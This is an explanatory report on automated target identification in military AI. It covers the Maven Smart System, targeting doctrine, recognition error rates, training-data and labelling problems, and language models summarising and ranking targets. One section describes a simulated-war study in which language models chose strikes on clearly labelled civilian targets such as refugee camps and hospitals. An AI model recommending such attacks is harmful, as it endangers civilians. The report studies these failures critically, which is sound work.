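# Automated Target Identification in Military AI: Training Data, Traceability and Responsibility for Errors

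## How software identifies targets, and where people decide

Automated target identification uses software to find military objects in sensor data, such as drone video, satellite photographs or radar returns, and to propose which of them to attack. Armed forces adopted it mainly because they collect far more imagery than their analysts can review. Programs range from simple ones that draw a box around a vehicle in a video frame to elaborate ones that compile lists of proposed targets. In most publicly known uses, a person still approves the strike, though software has often shaped what that person sees.

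Much of the public evidence concerns one American platform, the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. At that rate, about 340 targets a day, it matters greatly which checks people still make and which they leave to the software.

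### One target's path

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on targeting, divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of which weapons would have the intended effect, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment of the results. A new edition replaced this one in September 2024, but the U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), an instruction to its intelligence staff, still uses the same six phases. The phases can overlap and need not run in strict order.

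The phases describe the work of a headquarters, and an example shows where software comes in. Suppose a drone films a walled yard with several trucks in it. A recognition model first performs detection, marking the parts of each frame that probably contain something of interest. It then performs classification, assigning each marked part to one of the classes it has learned, such as "truck" or "rocket launcher", usually with a confidence score. Many models do both in one pass. At best, the software has now established what the objects look like, but it has no information about who owns the trucks or what the yard is for.

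That has to come from intelligence records. Each American regional command keeps a database of targets in its area, tied to its war plans, and folders of evidence on particular sites. An analyst, or the software, compares the yard's location with these entries. If an entry describes the yard as a missile unit's depot, the trucks become of much greater interest as possible targets. If the entry is wrong, everyone who relies on it repeats the mistake.

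A staff that wants the yard attacked nominates it. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* gives the next steps, in order, as vetting, validation, listing and prioritization. In vetting, intelligence staff check whether the evidence supports the description of the target. In validation, the staff check whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders governing when troops may use force. A target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how or when forces may attack it.

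Protected places go onto a separate no-strike list. In a reservation about this list in NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Germany pointed out that a place may be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking a listed place does not always break the law. A more serious limitation is that the list can protect only places that somebody has recognised as protected. Military experts told Albergotti (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026) that the command would have taken a site off its target list once anyone had identified it as a school.

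Specialists then measure the yard's exact coordinates, choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to civilians and civilian property nearby. The Air Force requires the analysts who make these estimates to pass an accredited course, though the qualification never expires. A military lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement, but the commander, or someone the commander has authorized, approves the list of targets. Crews plan the mission and carry out the strike. Afterwards, intelligence staff review the weapon's video and other sources to judge what it hit and how much damage it did, and their assessments can be used in a later investigation.

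Targets that planners chose well in advance usually get one more human review. Former military leaders told Albergotti that this review took place in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would ask for computer analysis of satellite images to find changes over time. People therefore make decisions at many points in the process, but most of them work from the same folder. If an entry in it is outdated, later reviewers are not much more likely than the first to catch the error unless they check new imagery or another independent source.

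How much of this happens depends on the time available. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish deliberate targeting, for targets that planners know about in advance, from dynamic targeting, for those that turn up during operations, such as a launcher that has just left its shelter. Dynamic targeting follows a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), usually within the current 24-hour period. The same general standards apply, but according to the manual, staff may describe such a target in less detail before the strike.

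Deliberate targeting can lead to mistakes when an identification is out of date, just as dynamic targeting can when one is rushed. Italy's reservation to the NATO doctrine holds that the requirement to always obtain positive identification during the execution phase applies only to dynamic targeting. On that reading, forces could attack a planned target based on an identification made long before.

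### Three kinds of system

Public argument about "AI targeting" often runs together three sorts of software that do quite different jobs.

Automatic target recognition covers only the detection and classification steps. Project Maven, the American programme from which the present platform grew, began with these steps. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, its first models were meant to find 38 classes of object, chosen largely for the fight against the Islamic State, in drone video and still images. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the work, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

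A decision-support system, such as the Maven Smart System, gathers, ranks or recommends targets for people who decide whether to strike. It may contain recognition models, but it also handles maps, reports, target lists and weapons, and a mistake can enter through any of them.

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Harpy, a drone that Israel Aerospace Industries has made for decades, is a standard example. It circles over an area until it detects the emissions of an enemy radar, then dives onto the radar. It needs no camera or modern machine learning to do this, so a weapon's autonomy doesn't depend on how sophisticated its software is.

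Many weapons in use do not cross that line. Ukrainian drone makers have built software that can follow a target by itself, but every company that spoke to Military Times in March 2026 said a human operator makes the final decision to strike. The operator of such a drone and the commander who approves a Maven list both count as human decision-makers, but their situations are quite different because the operator is watching one object and the commander may have hundreds of entries to approve.

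### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began with a memorandum of 26 April 2017, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). In it, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up a team to turn the department's data into usable intelligence faster. The team's first task was to partly automate the review of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The memorandum told the team to organise data labelling, obtain algorithms for detecting and classifying objects, and fit them into existing military systems in 90-day bursts. Breaking Defense (2017) wrote that this was not an AI "with its finger on the launch button".

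The models reached the field quickly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, dates their introduction in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Google, the first technology partner, left the project in 2018 after protests over its part in AI targeting, and Palantir took its place. Shabibi describes two separate changes that the project then made: it trained recognition models on huge quantities of drone and satellite imagery, and it brought the different feeds together on a single screen, which became the Maven Smart System.

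The platform now combines more than 150 data inputs, including intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Users can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program. Albergotti reports that the system can suggest targets and help staff rank the ways of hitting them, down to details such as fuel and munitions. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven is used between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. They said that before the attack on Iran, it cut much of the staff's work on target lists from hours to several minutes.

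Use of Project Maven's AI system has spread fast. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five commands. Harper reports that by September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January, and that a March 2026 memorandum had ordered that it become a permanent budgeted programme. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that NATO bought the system for its European headquarters in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026. Germany and France, however, have not adopted it for their own forces.

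Defense officials say they used Maven "to identify and bomb" more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Albergotti found that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites tend to come from lists that people have compiled over decades. For many of the 2,000 targets, then, "identify" may mean only that the software retrieved and ranked a site already in the database, not that a model recognised anything in an image. The same officials say the platform helps process some six million pages of text a day, so much of its work does not involve images.

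Maven later began using a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. In March 2026 Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's model Claude. Accounts of what Claude did there vary. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents. People familiar with the technology told the BBC that officials passed data from Maven to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, and often used it in compiling one-page briefs for their superiors. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, but gives no source for this. Summarising is the best supported of these uses. The legal drafting, if it happened, would matter most, because a lawyer would begin the review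 from a text written by the system that had ranked the target.

It is also unclear when Maven stopped using Claude. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026, after the company insisted on limits to the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He said the models now available to Maven's users included ChatGPT and Grok. But the BBC reported on 5 October that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Both statements could be true if the later use was outside Maven. Anyone investigating a particular strike would need the date to work out which model summarised the evidence.

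### Training data and intelligence records

In automated targeting, "bad data" can mean faulty training data or a faulty intelligence record. Training data are the labelled examples from which a recognition model learns, such as thousands of images in which someone has marked every tank. An intelligence record is a stored entry that classifies a particular place or person, which a targeting system takes as input.

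An experimental US Air Force targeting program got most of its identifications wrong in real conditions while reporting high confidence, according to a 2021 account that Military Times recalls. Major General Daniel Simpson attributed this to "the wrong training data". The February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, involved a faulty record. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site had been entered into Maven with an uncorrected classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

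Recognition errors and outdated database entries need different fixes. When a model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, engineers have to collect new examples, correct labels, retrain and test again. Better training images would not have corrected the Minab entry, because fixing a record requires someone to notice that the world has changed and make sure that the correction reaches the database planners use. A recognition error can also become an intelligence record if an analyst accepts a false detection and files it. Later users may then have no way of telling that the record began as a model's detection.

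### What the law requires of an attacker

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies no matter what software an attacker uses. Its main written rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties below as binding.

The principle of distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A building is usually a military objective because of its use or purpose, which a recognition model cannot determine from the appearance of its roof.

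Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The comparison depends on an estimate of who is nearby, so an error about the neighbouring building can make it wrong even if the record identifies the target correctly.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take, as far as practically possible in the circumstances ("feasible"), to avoid or reduce civilian harm. They include verifying that the target is a military objective, choosing weapons and timing to limit the harm, and calling off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Automated targeting most directly affects verification. United Nations investigators, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to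 verify" the Minab target. It is hard to say what was feasible for people who had hundreds of targets to approve and software that had already ranked them.

Investigators of a mistaken strike therefore have to ask whether the data used to train the model and describe the target were sound. They also have to ask whether anyone can trace the error through the software and the human decisions to its source, and who is responsible for it.

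## How often recognition models are wrong, and why

A recognition model can miss a real target or flag something harmless as one. A missed launcher may fire on troops, and a bus flagged as a target may end up on a strike list. How often each error happens depends partly on the model and partly on where people use it, so a model that scores well on one set of images can do poorly on another.

### Training and scoring a model

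Engineers start with images in which people have labelled the objects, and divide them into three sets. The model learns from the training set. It predicts a class for each image, a program compares the prediction with the label, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many passes, most of the predictions match the labels. Engineers use the validation set, which the model does not learn from, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They reserve the test set for the final score and ideally use it only once. If they keep changing the model until its test score improves, they have in effect trained it on the test set.

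Even a separate test set can be too easy. Successive frames of a drone video are almost identical, and so are radar images of one vehicle taken from neighbouring directions. Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that a random split would put such near-copies in both the training and the test set. The model could then score well by memorising particular images. Wrong labels also distort the score, because the test counts some correct answers as errors.

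Engineers score a model that looks for one kind of target by sorting its answers into four groups in a table called a confusion matrix. In an invented example, a model examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers.

| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Really a launcher | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| Really another vehicle | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 (true negatives) |

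Three ratios follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds, or true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). Here it is 90 ÷ 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of other objects that the model flags, or false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives). Here it is 495 ÷ 9,900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are targets, or true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives). Here it is 90 ÷ 585, or about 15%.

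About 85 of every 100 flags are wrong, even though the model finds nine in ten launchers and wrongly flags only one in twenty other vehicles. Other vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. If half the vehicles in a test were launchers, the same model would have a precision of about 95%. A developer could honestly report that figure, but it would be badly misleading about the model's precision on a road where launchers are rare.

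*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article on military testing, lists accuracy, precision and recall as common measures. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, and it is nearly useless for rare targets. A program that never flagged anything would find no launchers, yet it would be 99% accurate, compared with 95% for the model above.

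The balance between the two errors also depends on the confidence threshold that engineers choose. The model gives each answer a confidence score and raises a flag only when the score is above the threshold. Suppose engineers raise the threshold until the model finds only 70 of the launchers but flags just 1% of the other vehicles. It now flags 99 harmless vehicles and precision rises to about 41%, but it misses 30 launchers instead of 10. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. A low threshold may suit a search in which analysts will examine every flag, while a decision to strike requires far more certainty. The confidence score can be read as a probability only if tests have shown that, for example, answers with a score of 90% are right about nine times in ten.

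Real searches are often harder than the example, because the software must also find the vehicles. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told The Cipher Brief that the object his analysts are looking for takes up about 0.02 percent of a satellite picture. A model could mistakenly flag nearly anything else in the picture.

### When conditions change

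Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which people use it. Suppose the launcher model moves to a new region where its recall falls to 60% and its false-positive rate rises to 10%. It then flags 60 launchers and 990 other vehicles, and precision drops to about 6%. The screen may look no different, so the staff would learn of the change only by checking a sample of flags against another source.

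In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force targeting program that performed poorly when conditions changed. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, engineers had trained it to find a single missile seen at a slant, then asked it to find several missiles from almost directly above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* calls the change "a subtle tweak". Military Times reports that the program's accuracy was about 25%, while its confidence was 90%. "It was confidently wrong," Simpson said. The 90% was therefore not a measured success rate in the new conditions.

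That is one rough figure from a general's talk, but Shaya has since measured a similar effect under controlled conditions. The experiment used ATRNet-STAR, a public collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models, and varied the depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down). Every network trained on the same number of images. When the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, the networks named the right vehicle 57% of the time on average, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The average fell to 39% at a 30-degree difference and 26% at 45 degrees.

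Training at more angles did not help when the number of images was fixed. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71% when tested at 45 degrees, while one that divided its images between 15 and 30 degrees scored 64%, apparently because it had fewer examples from 30 degrees, the more useful angle. Much larger collections might change this result, but Shaya did not test them.

Armed forces' image libraries are likely to cover some vehicles well and have gaps for others. Shaya simulated this by giving networks training images at the test angle for 30 vehicle models and withholding them for the other 10. When the training and test angles for those 10 differed by 45 degrees, accuracy on them was 9%, compared with 22% when no vehicle had training images at the test angle. The networks misidentified nearly 90% of the images of those 10 as one of the 30 models they had seen at that angle. Shaya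 suspects that the networks had learned to use the appearance of the angle itself as a clue to the vehicle model.

If military models behave the same way, a model trained on many overhead images of enemy launchers but few of local buses could misidentify some buses as launchers. Some of these errors can be avoided without a better model. The software usually records the sensor's angle, so it can compare that angle with those in the library and send the image to an analyst when the difference is large, as Shaya recommends.

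Recognition can also fail when conditions other than angle change. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that sea spray on a drone boat's lens could stop an algorithm from tracking a ship. Testers can include spray, snow or smoke once somebody has thought of them, but they will always leave out some conditions, and an enemy has a strong incentive to look for those.

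### Learning the background

Some models do well by relying on a learned shortcut, a clue that separates the classes in the training data but has nothing to do with the objects themselves. If every photograph of a tank showed snow and every photograph of a truck showed sand, a model could classify them all correctly by telling snow from sand.

The best-documented military example comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. In the late 1990s, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. Researchers have compared SAR recognition methods on it ever since, and neural networks now identify about 99% of its test images correctly.

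The trouble is that collectors often took all the images of a vehicle against the same background, so the ground differs from class to class, according to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023). That paper cites an earlier experiment in which a network trained only on clutter, the radar echo from the ground, identified the vehicle correctly over 40% of the time. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes the effect to the clutter's texture and to how brightly each vehicle stands out from it. Researchers had raised the problem as early as 2004.

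Shaya repeated the experiment in 2026 with a modern network, training and testing it on images whose middle had been blanked out, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still classified 73% of the images correctly, against 10% for guessing. This shows that the ground contains clues to the vehicle's identity, though a network given the whole image might not use them. In an older study that Shaya cites, removing the clutter around the vehicle cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, which suggests that classifiers do use these clues. Some of that drop may have occurred because the altered images were unlike those the classifier was trained on.

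Newer data have not solved the problem. The makers of ATRNet-STAR collected images in five scenes, partly to avoid MSTAR's single grass field, but Shaya found that a network could still identify 63% of its vehicles with the vehicle blanked out. The standard test for this dataset divides the images at random, so near-copies of the same ground probably account for part of that score. The more useful test trains networks on two simple scenes and tests them on three cluttered ones:

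| What the network could see | Accuracy on the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 97% | 23% |
| Background only | 76% | 7% |
| Vehicle only | 95% | 31% |

Hiding the background raised accuracy on the new scenes by 8 points, so the background was misleading the network there. But even with the background hidden, accuracy fell from 95% to 31% on the new scenes, so the shortcut explains only part of the failure. The "vehicle only" images kept a margin of ground around most vehicles, which may have contributed. Vehicles may also give different echoes in different surroundings. Even if a developer removed the shortcut entirely, the network would still be wrong about two times in three on new scenes.

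Larger models do not necessarily help. SARATR-X, which had already been trained on about 180,000 SAR images, was 4 to 6 points better than the ordinary network at naming vehicles it could not see, and it scored only 17% on whole images of new scenes. Shaya tested only one such model with one training method. The dataset's makers found SARATR-X slightly better than the ordinary network, at about 20%, but 17% and 20% are both far too low to rely on.

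Researchers have tried other remedies. The method in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* trains a network to represent a vehicle the same way whatever ground it stands on. Simulation can supply views that nobody has collected, but *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that models trained on simulated images do poorly on real ones. It tries mixing images from two simulators so that networks depend less on the quirks of either. A wider survey, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), also finds that models score well on benchmarks but have limited success in unfamiliar conditions.

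Armed forces have far more data than these public collections, much of it secret, so their models may be better or worse than the published ones. But anyone with the training images can easily repeat the check by blanking out the targets, retraining the model and comparing the new score with the original.

### Published figures for Maven

Project Maven's first models were poor. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after they began to use it, more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson told Hendrix that one reason was that the software judged each frame of video separately. It would detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next, so the marks on the screen flickered and distracted the analysts.

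For some new tasks, Maven's staff had little to train a model on. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that staff building an algorithm to find submarines discovered that the hard drives on the navy's P-8 submarine-hunting planes were wiped after every mission. The navy resisted at first, but the staff eventually got the data and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from other sources, such as ships, buoys and port cameras.

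The best-known figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, they show that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in adverse conditions, such as bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, and computer vision has improved a great deal since, so they are weak evidence about the software that the United States used in Iran. If "60%" means that Maven found 60 of every 100 real objects, it also measures only recall and doesn't show how many harmless objects the software flagged. In the invented example, recall was 60% but precision was 6%.

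No newer measurement of Maven's accuracy has become public. Officials mostly publish figures about speed, and none of the figures cited here measures how often the targets were right. When Whitworth raised the idea of a report card for AI with The Cipher Brief in 2025, he cited an 80% improvement in latency, the delay before the models produce a result. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports an official's estimate that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models a further five times. It adds that about 20 people with Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

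NGA probably has better data than it publishes. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's recognition as highly accurate. According to MeriTalk, the agency has written criteria for judging models' accuracy and reliability, along with a standard "model card", a summary of what a model is for and how it performed. It has accredited two models this way, including one in Maven. Publishing recall and precision by region and weather, even without naming the targets, would tell the public more about how often the models are wrong than another figure for speed would, although an adversary could exploit the weaknesses it revealed.

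### When language models rank and describe targets

Language models add a different source of error because they work on reports, database entries and the results of other models. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. If those detections were as unreliable as the ones in the launcher example, 495 of every 585 would be harmless vehicles, and a convincing account of an enemy unit's movements could be based mainly on false detections.

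A language model can also make errors when all its inputs are correct. It may state something that appears in none of its sources, which is known as hallucination. It may merge reports about two neighbouring buildings, or omit the one line that dates the last confirmed sighting to three years ago. When it ranks targets, it may give too much weight to a vividly written report. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* shows that such errors are a practical concern in military trials. They are harder to notice than a box around the wrong vehicle, because a false sentence reads as well as a true one and a reviewer has to check the sources to tell them apart.

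The two kinds of model are also becoming less distinct. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) takes the same radar data and applies models that describe images and answer questions about them. A model that misidentifies a vehicle could then give the analyst a fluent but wrong explanation of what it is.

Detection scores do not measure how well a model summarises evidence or ranks targets. A detection test compares each answer with a label, but a summary has no single correct wording, and two competent officers may rank the same targets differently. Testers would have to check whether the sources support each statement in a summary and whether the summary keeps the doubts recorded in them. They could also present the same evidence in a different order and see whether the ranking changes.

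*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used a simulated air war to test what general-purpose models recommend when they know exactly what a target is. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each run, one model played all six invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy and strikes on military, dual-use or civilian targets. Dual-use targets, such as railway stations, serve both soldiers and civilians. Civilian targets had plain names such as "refugee camp" and "civilian hospital", so a model couldn't mistake them for anything else.

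Llama chose at least one civilian target in about two thirds of its 30 runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per run, respectively. Since a run allowed up to 252 actions, these strikes were a small share of the choices, though any one of them would probably be a war crime if a commander knowingly carried it out. The strikes the models chose also became more harmful as the runs went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty value based on past attacks, and the average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

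The study also tested for regional bias by setting an otherwise identical crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Region made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes, but Gemini chose about 80% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and Llama chose about 50% more in Eastern Europe. With only ten runs for each model in each region, the study could easily have missed smaller biases.

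It is debatable how far this applies to real targeting. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and no human players faced the same choices for comparison. Newer models have replaced all three models, and military versions may behave differently. The models were also playing governments at war, a very different task from summarising a target folder for an analyst. The finding most likely to apply to real targeting is that models differ. An army that swaps one language model for another may change which targets its staff see first, even if the recognition software stays the same.

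Giving the models narrower tasks is one way to limit these errors. Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that when the task is restricted, operators can still judge what a sensible result looks like and second-guess the software. That only helps if they have time to check. Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding, according to GZERO Media (2026). At the higher rate, serious errors in 1% of cases would mean 50 a day. People have assured Manson that the technology's capacity for error can be kept well under control, but she told NPR (2026) that this needs continual testing.

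### Machines compared with tired analysts

The case for recognition software is strongest when nobody would otherwise look at the images. CSIS cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. A model that finds 60% of the objects in those unviewed images is a clear gain, provided someone checks what it finds. Software is also unaffected by fatigue. Kraus writes that during a raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2021 that AI had cut decision time in a simulated battle from as much as five hours to one and improved accuracy.

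Some of Maven's staff make much stronger claims. One told Manson that an algorithm would never have fired in a 2011 friendly-fire incident, and another argued that using AI on drone video earlier would have saved the ten civilians killed by an American strike in Kabul in 2021. These are guesses about events where Maven was not used. Researchers could test such claims by running the software on the original video, mixed with ordinary footage to count false alarms too.

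The 60% and 84% figures cannot settle whether people or machines identify targets more accurately, partly because Military Times does not report whether the analysts were rested or working to a deadline. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, object to all such comparisons. They argue that a person also works out why something might be a target, and copes far better with dirt on a lens or gaps in a video feed. In their example, a machine scores 98% on a set of test scenarios and a trained soldier scores 88%. Under fire, the soldier would probably stop questioning the machine, although its higher average doesn't guarantee that it is right in that particular place. This is a good argument against simple picture tests, but people and machines could still be compared on the whole task if the test measures the final decisions.

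A convincing trial would use footage from places absent from the training data, with targets as rare as they are in the field and a reliable record of what each object was. Some analysts would work without the software and others with it, at the start and end of a shift, with and without a deadline. The software would also run by itself. Testers would report missed targets and false positives separately for each arrangement. Jatho and Kroll also insist on testing people and machines as one system.

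In the launcher example, the same software can produce very different results depending on how carefully people review its output. The model flags 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles. If careful reviewers keep all the launchers and reject nine in ten of the others, about 50 harmless vehicles stay on the list and precision rises from 15% to about 64%. If hurried reviewers keep all the launchers but reject only half of the others, about 250 harmless vehicles remain and precision is about 27%.

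## Where training data come from and who labels them

A recognition model learns whatever distinctions its labelled examples contain, including mistaken ones. Most of these mistakes are unintentional and come from ordinary decisions about what to film, which images to keep and how to label what they show. CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024), by Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists the usual steps in handling data: collecting or generating them, cleaning, labelling, storing, transferring, and archiving or deleting them.

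### Collecting and selecting images

Much military footage was recorded because a commander wanted to watch a particular place, and engineers only later use it for training. Shabibi reports that Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, and that several defence contractors were involved in the work. Such footage probably includes many views of suspected militants' compounds and very few of ordinary bus stations.

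Hours of video are a poor measure of variety. At 30 frames a second, one hour contains 108,000 frames, but if the drone circled a single yard, they may all show the same three trucks. Engineers can keep most near-copies from appearing in both the training and test sets by splitting the footage by place and date before extracting frames. Missing seasons are harder to notice. If every flight took place in the dry months, the model has no examples of flooded roads, and testing it on footage from the same flights won't reveal the gap.

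Other sources of data have different gaps:

- Satellite and radar images cover large areas, but researchers tend to use whatever they can get. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, reviewed 76 papers on detecting ships and related tasks. Radar images were the most common material, and many datasets came from public sources such as Google Earth and Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites.
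- Intercepted communications require someone to judge what a speaker meant. Noon Post, a site strongly hostile to Israel, cites a 2025 Guardian report that the Israeli signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, trained a language model on large amounts of Palestinian text and speech. Such a model might easily find people who spoke angrily about soldiers, but anger is weak evidence that someone plans an attack.
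- Synthetic images come from a computer model of an object and its surroundings. The program knows where it placed every part, so the labels are cheap and exact. The scenes contain only what their designers thought to include, however.

Cleaning training data removes errors and irrelevant material, but it can also remove useful data. *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* (Kot, Nebe and Taddeo, 2025) argues that training on messy battlefield data makes models more robust. It gives the example of a drone's flight log, which records how enemy jamming disrupted the drone's link to its operator. An engineer who deletes blurred or interrupted recordings as defective may remove the only examples of the conditions the model will face.

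### Labelling objects

Annotators label the images using instructions that list the classes and settle awkward cases, such as whether to mark a truck half hidden by a tree. If the instructions don't cover a case, each annotator has to choose, and the model learns a mixture of their habits. When an annotator overlooks a launcher, the training procedure usually treats that part of the image as background and penalises the model for finding the launcher.

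Giving the same images to two annotators reveals some of these problems, but the percentage of labels that match can be misleading when targets are rare. Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 vehicles. They agree that 10 are launchers and 970 are trucks. They disagree about the other 20, and each calls a different 10 of them launchers. They agree on 98% of all the vehicles, but on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them called a launcher.

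A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each annotator uses "launcher" 2% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.02² + 0.98², or about 96.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.961) ÷ (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

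When annotators disagree about a label, a project can take a majority vote or ask a senior analyst to decide. In both cases the dataset usually keeps only the final label, so the model trains on a disputed launcher label as if everyone had been sure of it. Even when annotators agree, the label may be wrong, because two people looking at the same blurred image can make the same mistake. A project can often check a tank's class against better evidence, such as a photograph from the ground or the wreck.

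Labels can also become outdated. Maven's first 38 classes suited the fight against the Islamic State. A model whose only class for small craft is "fishing boat" will either miss an explosive drone boat or classify it as a fishing boat. Adding a new class means rechecking the old images, since any drone boats in them carry the wrong label.

Reusing datasets creates further errors. Kot and colleagues note that each part of the US defence department has developed its own vocabulary for data. If one service calls every tracked armoured vehicle a tank and another reserves the word for those with a large gun, merging their datasets trains the model on contradictory labels, even if both labelled their images carefully. Later users can correct the labels only if the original labelling instructions are stored with the images.

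### The Zhousidun warship images

Armed forces rarely let outsiders see their training data. In August 2023, researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found an apparent exception on Roboflow, a public site for sharing datasets. The dataset, called Zhousidun after the Chinese term for the US Navy's Aegis combat system, contains 608 images of American destroyers and allied warships. Its makers drew boxes around the ships' radars and missile launchers, whereas most academic datasets mark only the whole ship.

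The account name pointed to ShanghaiTech University, but Gupta and colleagues could not establish who made the dataset or why. They suggest its creator may have been a university researcher, a navy scientist or even a student hoping to impress an employer. The dataset is therefore weak evidence about what the Chinese military uses. But its images came from news and military websites and low-quality screenshots of Google Earth, so it shows how much anyone can assemble without a drone or a satellite.

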